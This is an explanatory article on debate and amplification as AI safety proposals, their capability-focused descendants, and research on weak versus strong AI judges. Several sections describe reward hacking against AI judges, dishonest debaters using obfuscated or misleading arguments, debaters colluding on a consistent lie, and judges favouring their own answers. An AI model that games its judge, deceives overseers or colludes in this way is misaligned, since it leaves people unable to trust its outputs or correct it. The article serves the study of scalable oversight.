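# Safety properties lost when AI debate and amplification became capability techniques

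## Debate, amplification and the techniques that followed

Debate and iterated amplification are methods for training AI systems on tasks that people cannot judge unaided. Researchers at OpenAI proposed both in 2018 as safety methods, intended to let people keep influencing what a system learns once it knows more or reasons better than they do. Developers have since built many techniques with a similar structure, which they use mainly to make language models better at mathematics, programming and other kinds of reasoning.

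Both proposals start from a shortage of training signal, the information about how well a learning system has done. In supervised learning, the signal is a set of examples to copy. In reinforcement learning, the system makes attempts and gets a numerical reward for each one, and an algorithm adjusts the system's internal weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The rules of Go supply the reward for playing the game, and people can supply examples for labelling photographs. But Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, pointed to tasks such as setting economic policy or securing a large computer network, where nobody can demonstrate the right behaviour or score it, except perhaps by waiting years for the results.

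The usual solution is a proxy, an easy measurement that tends to correlate with what people want. Christiano and colleagues gave the example of using satisfaction ratings as a proxy for long-term benefit to society. Training a system to maximize those ratings may lead it to keep up false appearances or manipulate the raters. Raising the measured reward by exploiting errors in the measurement, without doing the task better, is called reward hacking.

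### Safety debate as a training procedure

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed to let two AI systems argue in front of a human judge. The game has five steps:

1. Both debaters receive the same question.
2. Each states an answer, and the two answers may agree.
3. The debaters take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. The judge reads the exchange and decides who won.
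5. The verdict sets the rewards, and training makes each debater more likely to win.

The game is zero-sum, so if the first debater's reward is r, the second's is −r. Rewards of r and 1 − r create the same incentives because their total is also fixed. The judge's instructions could be as short as "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing."

The running example is a question about where to go on vacation. Two debaters, Alice and Bob, propose Alaska and Bali respectively. Bali sounds warmer, and a judge might be tempted to stop there. Alice then points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, a flaw the judge had not thought of, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debate continues until one side resigns because it has nothing left to say that could change the judge's mind. It doesn't end when the judge feels certain,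 since a judge could have felt certain of Bali after the second statement and of Alaska after the third. Debaters also can't change their answers. If Alice responds to Bali by switching to Hawaii, she loses, because Bali was a good enough objection to Alaska. The full case for any destination is an enormous tree of points and counterpoints, and the judge sees only one path through it, chosen by two opponents who each look for the branch that most damages the other's case.

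The debaters learn by self-play, in which the system trains against copies of itself. A debater that starts out random faces an equally random opponent, so it can win with very little skill. As it improves, so does its opponent, and the difficulty rises without anyone having to design harder exercises. Irving and colleagues took this method from game-playing programs, above all DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero. They expected another model to learn to predict human verdicts and replace the human judge most of the time, because training needs far more debates than people have time to judge.

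The debates described so far take place during training. Irving and colleagues wrote that "at test time it suffices to stop after step 2", so a user would get an answer without a debate. Having models debate a user's question at the time of use is a different technique with the same name. It leaves the weights unchanged, so the verdict doesn't reward or penalize either debater, and the debate doesn't make honest answers more likely next time. Any honesty the models show was there before the debate began. Such debates may still improve an answer or help a judge, and researchers have good reasons to study them, but the 2018 safety argument relies on incentives, which work through training.

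### Amplification and distillation

Amplification gets its training signal from answers that a human expert produces with help from copies of the model. The expert receives a hard question, such as what the largest risks are in a hundred-page design document. Without having to read the whole document, the expert asks a series of smaller questions, each answered by a copy of the current model, and after a fixed number of rounds combines the replies into an answer. Together they can handle questions that neither could handle alone. After this amplification step comes distillation, in which the model learns to give the team's answers directly, without subquestions or human help. The cycle then repeats with the improved model as the assistant.

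*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) defines imitative amplification as repeatedly training a model M to imitate Amp(M), the procedure in which a human answers a question with access to M. As M improves, so does Amp(M), so the training target keeps changing.

Christiano and colleagues described how training should proceed. At first the model answers at random, so an expert working with it does no better than alone, and the model learns to copy the simple answers the expert can give without help. The expert can then use the model to answer slightly harder questions by breaking them into simple pieces. The model learns these answers too, and the process repeats with harder questions. If everything works, the final model's answers approximate those of an exponentially large team of copies of the expert. However, training discards the breakdown into subquestions,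 so the model may reach its answers by a quite different method.

Human time is scarce here too, so a second model learns to imitate the expert's part, choosing subquestions and combining replies, and this imitator generates most of the training data. In the experiments, the imitator needed tens of thousands of examples, whereas learning the tasks directly from correct answers took tens of millions. Some of the human involvement in both proposals was indirect from the beginning. The imitator and the model that predicts verdicts learn from human decisions, but a person makes only a small share of the decisions that shape the final model.

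The pattern came from AlphaGo Zero, a Go program whose network suggests moves to guide a slow, 1,600-step search, which then picks the move. The network learns to predict the search's result, and a better network makes the next search stronger. Christiano's *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification* (2017) presented the program as a proof of concept for amplification, with the search as the amplification step and the network's training as distillation. The general method, called expert iteration, depends on an external objective, which in Go is winning the game. Amplification has no such objective, because what counts as a good answer is implicit in how the person splits up questions and weighs the replies, and the model has to learn the goal and the skill together.

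Irving and colleagues reported that they found debate while trying to understand amplification better. They considered the two roughly equivalent in theoretical reach, with one practical difference in who picks the points to examine. In amplification, a person or a model imitating a person picks them, whereas in debate an opponent picks them and is rewarded for picking well.

### Four properties that nobody had demonstrated

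The case for calling these methods safe rested on four properties, two for debate and two for amplification. Each was a hypothesis:

- A judge weaker than the debaters can still pick the right winner, because the debate narrows the dispute until it reaches a claim that the judge can check.
- Under zero-sum rewards honesty is the winning strategy, because each debater profits from exposing the other's lies.
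- A model that learns to imitate an aligned overseer, here a person with aligned assistants, comes out aligned itself, and so alignment survives each round of distillation.
- Human checks on what the system does keep it corrigible, that is, disposed to accept correction and shutdown and to help its overseers stay informed and in control, even as it becomes more capable.

The proposers acknowledged that they had tested little of this. Debate depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", and Irving and colleagues wrote that whether this is true in any given setting is an empirical question. Their one machine-learning experiment used pictures of handwritten digits. Two debaters saw the whole picture and argued for different digits by revealing one pixel at a time. The judge, an image classifier, saw only the revealed pixels. With six random pixels, the classifier named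 the right digit 59.4% of the time. With six pixels from a debate in which the liar had to commit to a false digit in advance, the honest debater won 88.9% of the time.

That is a real gain for a judge who sees less than the debaters, but this first experiment was far from the proposal. It had no human judge and used no language, and the experimenters told one debater to be honest and the other to lie. Although the proposal was a method for training debaters, the experiment didn't train any, because the game was small enough for a search program to play well from the start. OpenAI's announcement of the same title, *AI safety via debate* (2018), added that self-play has no theoretical guarantee of reaching good play or correct statements, and that humans might be poor judges.

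The evidence for amplification was similar. Christiano and colleagues tried it on five small algorithmic problems, such as finding the distance between two points in a network of 64, and the models learned almost as fast as they did from correct answers. A hand-written algorithm took the place of the human. They wrote that the experiments "don't shed any light on whether humans can decompose interesting real world tasks". The experiments provide even less evidence about the third and fourth properties, since a program that measures distances in a graph has no alignment to preserve and no person was there to correct it. In 2017 Christiano had thought that AlphaGo Zero's tree search would not preserve alignment if someone used it to pursue a real-world goal, but that letting an aligned model think for longer "might" preserve it.

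### Rewards from models and from programs

The later techniques differ from the 2018 proposals mostly in where the reward comes from. The common starting point is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict their preferences, and reinforcement learning trains the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

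In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), a model compares the answers. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic introduced the term in *Constitutional AI* (2022). They gave a model pairs of answers to hostile prompts and asked which answer better satisfied a principle from a short written list, which they called a constitution. This produced 182,831 comparisons for harmlessness. They combined these with 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness and trained a reward model on both sets. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes such methods as a trade-off. The developer saves the wages of human labellers but depends instead on the wording of the principles, or on whatever the labelling model absorbed in its own training.

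Reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR) drops the reward model. The name comes from *Tulu 3* (2024), a report on training open language models, which kept the RLHF objective and put a checking program in the reward model's place. For a prompt x and an answer y, training maximises the average of

v(x, y) − β · KL

where v is the program's score, KL measures how far the model has drifted from its starting point, and β sets the price of drifting. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists the usual checkers: proof checkers such as Lean, test suites for code, symbolic checks of mathematical answers, database lookups, the result of a game.

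Reward hacking can happen with either kind of reward. Bai and colleagues found that overtrained models became overly harsh or put boilerplate such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" into most replies to hostile prompts. The *Guide* argues that with a fixed program there is no flawed reward model to exploit, and the only failure left is an incorrect answer that passes the check. That is still reward hacking. A proof checker leaves little room for it if the formal statement is the right one, but a thin set of software tests leaves a good deal.

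Best-of-N sampling uses the same scorers without training the model. The model writes N answers to one question, a reward model, AI judge or checking program ranks them, and the user sees the top one. This uses more computation to get better answers, so it is a simple form of amplification in which no person takes part. If developers then train the model on the winning answers, they add distillation, and the process can repeat with the newly trained model.

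### Five families of descendants

In *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*, Du, Li and colleagues (2023) gave several copies of a chatbot the same question, showed each copy the others' answers, asked for an updated answer, and repeated this for a few rounds. The copies have no opposed rewards and no judge, and they usually end up agreeing. In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained a model by self-play on TicTacToe, a miniature version of poker and a negotiation game, and its scores in mathematics and general reasoning rose. In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) had one model invent and solve programming puzzles, and used a program that runs code to check the results.

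| Family | What supplies the verdict | Example | Link to the 2018 proposals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative debate | Nobody; the copies converge | Du and colleagues | Cites safety debate |
| AI judges | A model applying written principles | Bai and colleagues | Cites both |
| Self-play games | The rules of the game | Liu and colleagues | Shared structure only |
| Automated verifiers | A checking program | *Tulu 3*, Zhao and colleagues | Shared structure; roots in RLHF and AlphaZero |
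| Distillation loops | Whatever revises or ranks the slower work | First stage of Bai and colleagues | Structure of expert iteration |

The families overlap. *Absolute Zero* combines self-play with a verifier. Constitutional AI has a distillation stage before it uses an AI judge. In that stage, the model criticises and rewrites its own harmful answers, and a fresh copy of the underlying model then learns to produce the rewritten versions directly. Du and colleagues suggested using cooperative debate in a similar way, to generate better answers for training the original model.

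Du and colleagues called safety debate the work most similar to theirs and said it differed in using human judges. In that comparison, they did not mention its zero-sum reward or that it is a training method. Bai and colleagues cited the 2018 debate and amplification papers in a single sentence, as specific proposals for scaling up supervision, and presented their own method as an extension of RLHF. The personal ties were closer than this citation suggests, because Dario Amodei co-wrote all three papers and Bai and colleagues thanked Paul Christiano for discussions.

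Liu and colleagues, by contrast, cite neither proposal. They trace their method to TD-Gammon, a backgammon program of the 1990s, through AlphaGo to OpenAI Five, which played the video game Dota 2. Zhao and colleagues likewise compare theirs to AlphaZero. These techniques are better thought of as sharing a source with debate and amplification than as derived from them. Irving and colleagues remarked that one can view AlphaZero as debate with the rules of Go in place of the human judge. But the game programs came first, and the safety researchers replaced their external objective with human judgment. Self-play on games and training against verifiers kept the external objective.

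### Whether "lost" is the right word

Each of the four safety properties pairs a design feature with an effect it was meant to produce. The features can be observed in a system: a judge weaker than the debaters, opposed rewards, imitation of a team with a person in charge, and a human check on decisions. The effect is honesty, alignment or corrigibility, and in 2018 nobody had shown that the features produce it. Only the features can therefore be lost in the ordinary sense, and only by a technique that adopted the rest of the design. Cooperative debate fits that description well, but SPIRAL hardly does, because the methods it developed from never included a human judge.

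Dropping an arrangement whose effect was unproven also removes the argument for expecting that effect. Irving and colleagues considered rewarding both debaters whenever both seemed honest, but rejected the idea because nobody has a definition of honesty to apply in advance, and two debaters with a shared reward could agree on a consistent lie. Cooperative debate has no opposed rewards, so it lacks that defence against collusion, whatever its effect on accuracy.

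Keeping the structure of safety debate does not guarantee its safety effect either. The rewards in SPIRAL sum to zero at every step, as safety debate requires, but a model wins at TicTacToe by getting three in a row, which it can do in every game without making any true or false statements.

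## Why a weak judge was expected to be enough

In 2018, the weak judge had more theory behind it than the other three properties. Irving and colleagues based their argument on computational complexity theory, which sorts problems by the time or memory a computer needs to solve them. They replaced the human judge with a simple algorithm, H, and asked how hard a question two debaters could settle if H picked the winner.

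### From checking an answer to judging a dispute

H works in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps it needs grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. If the power is three, a question twice as long can take eight times as many steps. Complexity theorists use polynomial time as a rough boundary for what a computer can do in practice, and they call the yes-or-no questions inside it P. These are the questions the judge can answer alone, such as whether a list of names is in alphabetical order.

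A judge can handle harder questions if somebody supplies an answer to check. Suppose a school wants to know whether it can fit 200 exams into one week without giving any pupil two at once. Finding a timetable may take impossibly long, but checking one is quick. Such questions belong to NP, the class in which every "yes" has a proof that a polynomial-time algorithm can check, however hard the proof is to find. Irving and colleagues compared checking a supplied answer to ordinary reinforcement learning, where people score behaviour they couldn't have produced themselves.

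For many other questions, nobody knows of a proof short enough for the judge to read. Whether the first player can force a win from a given Go position depends on every reply to every move, but a second player can search for the most damaging reply. In a debate with one objection, Alice wins if she has an answer that survives every objection Bob could raise. Each further turn adds another answer or objection. If the number of turns can grow polynomially with the length of the question, optimal play settles every question in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory and unlimited time. Optimal play means that each debater always makes the best move against the strongest possible opponent.

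| What the judge sees | When the answer is "yes" | Class | Closest training method |
|---|---|---|---|
| The question q | H(q) is true | P | Supervised learning |
| An answer x | Some x makes H(q, x) true | NP | Reinforcement learning |
| An answer x and an objection y | Some x makes H(q, x, y) true for every y | Σ₂P, one level above NP | Two-round games |
| Polynomially many turns | "Some" and "every" alternate, once per turn | PSPACE | Games with a variable number of rounds |

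The judge is the same slow algorithm in every row. It can decide harder problems because of the debaters, who have unlimited computing power in the theorem. Irving and colleagues called this an analogy and didn't expect machine learning to solve everything in PSPACE. It led them to hope that a weak judge need not hold a strong system back, and that the only limits would be the models' own ability and the developers' skill in training them.

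### Ten halvings of a disputed total

A dispute over a long sum shows how little the judge has to do. Alice claims that 1,024 numbers add up to 51,300. The true total is 51,200, and Bob says she is wrong. Alice must now give a total for each half of the list, and she says 25,600 for the first 512 numbers and 25,700 for the rest. The judge checks only that these add up to 51,300. They do, so if the total is wrong, at least one of the halves must be wrong too, and Bob says it is the second. Alice splits that half in two, Bob picks the part he thinks is wrong, and they repeat this until one number remains, after ten halvings in all. To be consistent with her earlier claims, Alice has to say that this number is 147. The judge looks at the list, sees that it is 47, and gives Bob the win.

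The judge has done ten additions and read one number, whereas computing the full sum would have taken 1,023 additions. Alice could have hidden the error elsewhere or spread it over several numbers, but a false total always has at least one false half, which Bob can name. If she had told the truth throughout, the last number would have matched the list whichever halves Bob picked. Her best strategy is therefore to give the true total at the start.

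A patient judge could add 1,024 numbers unaided. Irving and colleagues used a task that would be hopeless without help, counting the prime numbers up to 2ⁿ. For n = 100, the best method they knew of takes roughly 2⁵⁰ steps, about a quadrillion. A debate halves the range about a hundred times, and the judge then tests whether a single number is prime.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, worked out how little of a debate such a judge has to read. Alice writes down every intermediate result of a computation with s elementary steps, and Bob points to one that he says is wrong. The judge reads Bob's pointer and three of Alice's values, a total of log₂(s) + 3 bits, or 23 bits for a computation of a million steps. The proof again assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power.

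If the last number had matched, the judge would have accepted the total after reading one number out of 1,024, trusting that Bob would have found any error. The essay *Debate Minus Factored Cognition* objects that the PSPACE result needs a judge who is limited but otherwise perfect, and who believes claims about large computations until somebody refutes them. It argues that with a judge who weighs each claim on its merits, debate can only solve problems in NP. When judging a sum, a person could mechanically accept unchallenged claims without believing either debater, but this is harder when the claims seem implausible.

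### Less time, less information and less skill

The judge in the theorem is weak only in that it has too little time to do the computation. It sees the whole question and makes no mistakes. People who supervise an AI system may also lack information that the system has, such as a document they haven't read, or lack the skill to reach the right answer even with the document and enough time. These weaknesses need different remedies. A quotation can fill a gap in information, and a good summary can save time, but a judge who doesn't understand the physics behind a question may still find both debaters equally plausible.

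In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) simulated a shortage of time, though their participants could consult a chatbot and there was no debate. Participants had five minutes to answer questions about a story of some 5,000 words, which normally takes 15 to 30 minutes to read. Someone who gets through only a third of a story also lacks information, so lack of time and lack of information are hard to separate in practice. The researchers also couldn't count on every participant being weak. One of the five scored 89% without any help, against 49% for the other four, and the researchers left that person out of the results.

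Many debate experiments weaken the judge by withholding information. The debaters can read a text, but the judge sees only what they quote from it. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, argued that this is a limited test of the theory because a superhuman system would also reason better than its judge. They added mathematics and logic questions in which the judge had the same information as the debaters but was a weaker model. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, noted that the advantage of debate shrinks once the judge can read the passage, which suggests that some of the gain comes from finding evidence rather than judging it better.

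A gap in skill is the hardest to reproduce in an experiment, because researchers need to know the right answer to score the judge. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) used people without expertise in the topic and models with lower benchmark scores as judges. They concluded that every existing set-up, including their own, only approximates the gap between people and a system that outperforms them. Success with a hidden text is therefore weak evidence for the theorem's claim about computation. The theorem also doesn't cover a judge who makes mistakes.

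### The pixel experiment of 2018

Irving and colleagues faced the same difficulty, since most AI systems of the time were weaker than people. So they gave the debaters more information than the judge instead of more skill, replacing "thinks better" with "knows more". In their game with handwritten digits, the judge saw only the pixels that the debaters revealed. They trained the judge beforehand on randomly chosen pixels and kept it fixed during the game, because training it alongside the debaters would have required the true answers, which a real judge doesn't have.

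| Pixels revealed | Judge's accuracy with random pixels | Honest debater's wins, liar free to adapt | Honest debater's wins, liar commits to a digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

Much of the gain came from the commitment, which stopped the liar from changing the lie as the game went on. The scoring was strict, because the researchers played a game for each of the nine false digits on an image, and the liar won the image if any one of those lies succeeded. Moving second also helped the honest debater. With six pixels and no commitment, it won 81.5% of the time when moving second and 67.4% when moving first.

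With random pixels, the classifier's mistakes were scattered across the digits, but in the debates, successful lies clustered on 8s and 9s. A dishonest debater could easily pass off a 5 as an 8, or a 4 as a 9. Irving and colleagues suspected that the rules were the cause, because debaters could reveal only the light pixels of a stroke. The honest debater could not show a dark spot where an 8 would have a line.

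"AI Safety via Debate" also describes a website where people could debate whether a hidden photograph showed a cat or a dog, with each debater allowed to reveal one pixel. The paper reports that lying was extremely difficult in informal games. If Alice truthfully says that a spot is the cat's green eye, Bob has to invent another explanation, such as a blade of grass, and then explain why there is no green above or below it. The paper left a formal test to later work. This game and the earlier one were both about plain facts in a picture, and any dispute could be settled by a pixel, which neither side could fake.

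### The premises, tried on a research plan

The halving argument depends on optimal play, a dispute that splits into checkable steps, and a judge who is reliable on the last step. A dispute over a sum can meet all three conditions. Suppose instead that Alice and Bob debate whether a charity should spend three years surveying 5,000 households to find out if free school meals improve exam results.

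Optimal play is a demanding assumption. In the sum, Bob can name the false half because he has added up both. If he knew only that the total was wrong, he would have to guess, and with Alice's error confined to one number he would find it on average once in 1,024 games. A reviewer of the survey plan can easily be in that position, expecting it to fail because similar surveys have failed, but not knowing which assumption is wrong. A dishonest debater can exploit this with an obfuscated argument, whose flaw neither side can locate. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, called the 2018 assumption of unlimited computing power too strong. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) had already replaced it with the assumption that the honest debater works in polynomial time, but its method covers fewer problems and requires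 debaters to write out their whole argument in a form that people can judge.

Some messy disputes do split into steps that a judge can check. The 2025 paper by Brown-Cohen and colleagues describes a debate over a large change to a program. Bob says that one function returns a wrong value, Alice traces through it, and Bob challenges a single call to a software library. Alice cites the library's documentation, and Bob replies that the live system runs a different version. The judge can look up the version number without understanding the program. Parts of the survey plan can be checked in a similar way. A calculation can show whether 5,000 households are enough to detect a given difference in exam results, and a contractor can quote a price for the fieldwork.

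Whether the plan is *wise* depends on how these points weigh against each other. Irving and colleagues proposed that one debater summarize the evidence and the other attack any part of the summary. They thought this would work perfectly where considerations combine by something as simple as addition, but were unsure about other cases. Forecasts are also a problem because halving fails for processes that involve chance. Alice could describe three years of fieldwork in which each month's luck is plausible but the final outcome is very improbable.

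Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, in *Writeup*, had similar trouble with human debaters in late 2019. The debaters understood a physics puzzle that confused the judge, such as whether the water level changes when a floating ice cube containing an air bubble melts. Dishonest debaters ignored questions, pretended to misunderstand them, or reinterpreted their own claims when challenged. Often they broke the problem down in a misleading way and then made claims that were each true, so their opponents couldn't point to a false part. Free-form debates didn't work reliably even with very smart judges who spent about an hour on them, and the team moved to structured rounds and cross-examination.

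Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) offer a partial answer in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, with an example from a social-science project. Suppose a statistical assumption counts as justified if most published papers on the subject are correct and support it. Alice says that two-thirds do, when in truth no more than half do. At least a sixth of all the papers are then false claims, and these make up at least a quarter of the papers on her list. If Bob checks one paper from the list at random, he has at least a one in four chance of catching her, so repeating the debate soon exposes her. If she instead claims only 50 papers out of 99, a single bad paper overturns her conclusion, and Bob would have to check all 50 to be sure of finding it. Under their protocol, Alice loses if her argument is that sensitive to single sub-claims.

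This will reject some correct arguments, but a case for the survey is weak if changing one rough judgement is enough to defeat it. The larger difficulty is that both sides must agree beforehand on how to combine the sub-claims. A majority vote among papers is one such rule, but nobody has a rule for combining sub-claims about whether a plan is wise.

The outcome of the debate then depends on whether the judge gets the last step right. The debaters choose that step, so a liar gains by steering towards whatever the judge gets wrong, as happened with the 8s and 9s in the pixel game. In the survey dispute, the last step might be whether a response rate of 40% is good enough, or whether better evidence in three years is worth more than meals now, and the judge has no list to consult. Li and colleagues, like earlier theorists, model human judgement as a black box that returns an answer, so their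 proofs can't establish that the answer is good. Irving and colleagues worried that people would judge such claims by what they already believed, and suggested majority votes, extra weight for better judges, and practice. They expected debate to work above some threshold of judging ability, and left experiments to determine whether people are above it.

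## How strong today's AI judges are compared with what they judge

In the 2018 proposal, the judge was a person or a model trained to predict that person's verdicts. Most AI judges today are general-purpose language models that follow written instructions, and for good practical reasons, developers usually pick one at least as capable as the model it judges. Irving and colleagues were worried about judges less capable than the debaters, but most experience with AI judges comes from the opposite situation.

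### From a prompt to a score

An AI judge receives a question, one or more answers and instructions for assessing them, and returns a verdict. *TrustJudge* (2025) includes a typical prompt for comparing two answers. The prompt instructs the model to act as an impartial judge, weigh qualities such as relevance, accuracy and depth, explain its choice briefly and finish with A, B or C, where C is a tie. It also instructs the model not to let the order or length of the answers affect the verdict, since both tend to sway AI judges. Other prompts contain a rubric, which is a list of criteria for the particular question. A stronger model sometimes writes the rubric in advance, as *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes.

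A judge can compare two answers or give a single answer a score. According to *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), an early study of the method, scores may miss subtle differences and fluctuate more than comparisons, but the number of possible comparisons grows with the square of the number of answers. In training, a model writes several answers to each question, and eight answers make 28 pairs. Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning over mathematical objects*, had the judge read each pair in both orders to cancel any preference for the first or second position, which makes 56 verdicts per question. Comparing seven answers with the eighth, again in both orders, takes 14.

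Judges also give inconsistent verdicts on the same item. *Beyond Leaderboards* (2026) reports a judge that changed its verdict on 16.2% of repeated items at temperature 0, which should make its output repeatable. Developers therefore often run the judge several times on each answer. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), Kenton, Janzer and colleagues sampled their judge eight times per answer and used the share of favourable votes as the reward, so six favourable votes gave 0.75. Averaging reduces random variation, but it can't remove a mistake that the judge makes every time.

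The same judge prompt can score a benchmark or supply a training reward. On a benchmark, the judge reads answers from a finished model, and its mistakes distort a ranking. Only training puts the judge under optimisation pressure, because the model is rewarded for whatever the judge accepts, and any type of wrong answer that gets through becomes more common. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) recounts that developers adopted AI verdicts as rewards after those verdicts had proved close enough to human judgements on many open-ended tasks. Such agreement is weak evidence of how reliable a judge will be once a model is training against it.

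For plain scoring, a judge does not need to be a leading model. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) compared 54 AI judges with human graders and placed 27 in its top tier. Two mid-sized open models, Llama-3-70B and Gemma-3-27B, each had a correlation of 0.88 with the human scores, compared with 0.87 for the much larger GPT-4.5.

### Why developers choose strong judges

The choice of judge can make a large difference in training. Aggarwal and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B, a small model with 1.7 billion parameters, on 3,000 mathematics problems without giving the judge the correct answers. They varied the judge and tested the model on five mathematics competitions.

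| Judge supplying the reward | Average score after training |
|---|---|
| None (the model before training) | 35.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 35.7 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, the same model as the one in training | 38.8 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 41.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | 41.9 |
| Qwen3-32B after extra training as a judge | 43.4 |

For the extra training, Aggarwal and colleagues collected answers from the small model, had GPT-OSS-120B label each one right or wrong, and trained the 32-billion-parameter judge to reproduce the labels. The same training didn't improve a 1.7-billion-parameter judge, and the model trained on its rewards scored only 37.8. They concluded that the judge needs to be substantially more capable than the model being trained. Size alone doesn't explain the results in the table, since the largest judge didn't come first and an 8-billion-parameter judge did worse than the small model judging itself.

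Another of their experiments shows that training with a mediocre judge can make a model worse, even when the judge has the correct answer. On 168 disputed cases, a small model built for checking answers agreed with human labels 83% of the time, compared with 95% for GPT-OSS-120B. Training a 4-billion-parameter model with the small checker lowered its average across several tests from 13.3 to 9.5. With GPT-OSS-120B as the checker, the average rose to 31.8.

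Companies that publish their methods often build a judge from their own models. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), a report on an open model from the Chinese company StepFun, describes a judge built from the company's own model at an earlier stage of training. The judge estimates how likely each answer is to beat a fixed reference. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) reports training a judge that scored 90.8 on a standard test of reward models, compared with 87.3 for a 235-billion-parameter judge.

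A strong judge gives a better training signal, but success with one can't show that a weak judge would have been enough, and the 2018 safety argument depended on weak judges being enough. When a 32-billion-parameter model grades a 1.7-billion-parameter one, the larger model can often solve the problem itself. Developers training the world's most capable model have no stronger model to use as a judge. They can use a copy of the model, an older or smaller model, people, or a checking program, and experiments with strong judges provide little evidence about how well any of these would work.

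### Training against a fixed opponent

Geoffrey Irving, the lead author of the 2018 debate paper, discussed this problem in an August 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation. When the interviewer suggested that superhuman Go programs cause no disaster, Irving replied that a Go model trained to beat an opponent of fixed strength "will quickly learn to be a bad Go player". It learns moves that work only against that opponent and then loses badly to a strong one. Irving had noticed the same effect as an amateur player when his own game got worse after too many matches against much weaker people.

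In self-play the opponent also improves, so bad habits stop working, but a frozen judge doesn't improve. Safety debate has an improving opponent and may have a fixed judge, and the hope is that the opponent's objections will protect the judge. An AI judge that reads an answer without an opponent lacks this protection. Irving believed, without inside knowledge, that companies had been training reasoning models against models' verdicts for some time, and said that this works for fuzzier tasks until it eventually breaks down.

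The breakdown can happen even when the judge is the larger model. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) reports experiments that trained small models on school mathematics, using frozen judges that had no access to the correct answers. The table gives the results for a model with half a billion parameters on problems held back from training.

| Judge | Answers the judge accepted, before and after | Answers that were correct, before and after |
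|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 68% → 100% | 33% → 9% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 57% → 91% | 33% → 25% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 47% → 58% | 33% → 33% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 60% → 88% | 33% → 30% |

This model stayed at 32% when rewarded for correct answers, so it was too weak to learn much from any reward, but the judges' rewards caused the sharp falls. A model three times its size gained about five percentage points when rewarded for correct answers and made no detectable gain when any of the judges set the rewards. The mistakes the judges missed were ordinary. In one problem, three people drew 5, 8 and 28 pictures. The model got each number right but added them to get 31 instead of 41, and the 7-billion-parameter judge accepted the answer.

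Training against the Indic team's judge weakened the model's ability to answer in the language the user asked for. The judge also never saw the model's hidden reasoning, so its verdicts didn't control the reasoning's length. When the developers rewarded the shortest reasoning, its average length fell from 6,020 characters to zero while the judge's score went up. Mixing in rewards from a checking program for 30% of the prompts didn't solve the problem.

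Judges that reason before giving a verdict may be harder to exploit. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) found severe reward hacking in models trained with judges that gave a verdict straight away. Models trained with reasoning judges also scored increasingly well with GPT-OSS-120B, the stronger judge that the study used as its gold standard. But GPT-OSS-120B is also an AI judge, and the smaller judges had learned from its preferences, so a trick that works on them may work on it too.

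### Faults that are there before training starts

Self-preference is hard to measure because a model that picks its own answer may be right. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses only pairs of answers of nearly equal quality. Twenty models, most of them from 2025, answered 100 everyday questions, such as how to clean a showerhead. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored the answers out of ten, and two answers counted as equal if their scores differed by no more than a quarter of a point. Each model then compared its own answers with equally good ones in both orders, and a choice counted only if it stayed the same. To measure self-preference, Yang and colleagues took the rate at which a model chose its own answer and subtracted the rate at which it stuck to a given answer when both came from other models.

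Eight of the twenty models favoured their own answers, nine favoured other models' answers, and three were close to neutral. LongCat-Flash-Chat, from the Chinese company Meituan, showed the strongest self-preference, choosing its own answer in 74% of comparisons (baseline 43%). Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed the weakest, choosing its own in 19% (baseline 42%). Having the judge pick the better answer separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, then taking the majority choice, reduced the bias by 31.5% on average.

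The definition of equal quality is the weak point, because it comes from two other AI judges. A check against groupings by three human experts found 79.8% agreement on deliberately close cases. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, instead compared each judge's ranking of its own answer with the other judges' rankings of that answer. All eight judges favoured themselves, by an average of 1.22 places out of eight. Even the judges whose answers came last overall did so, which means that good models recognising good work can't be the whole explanation.

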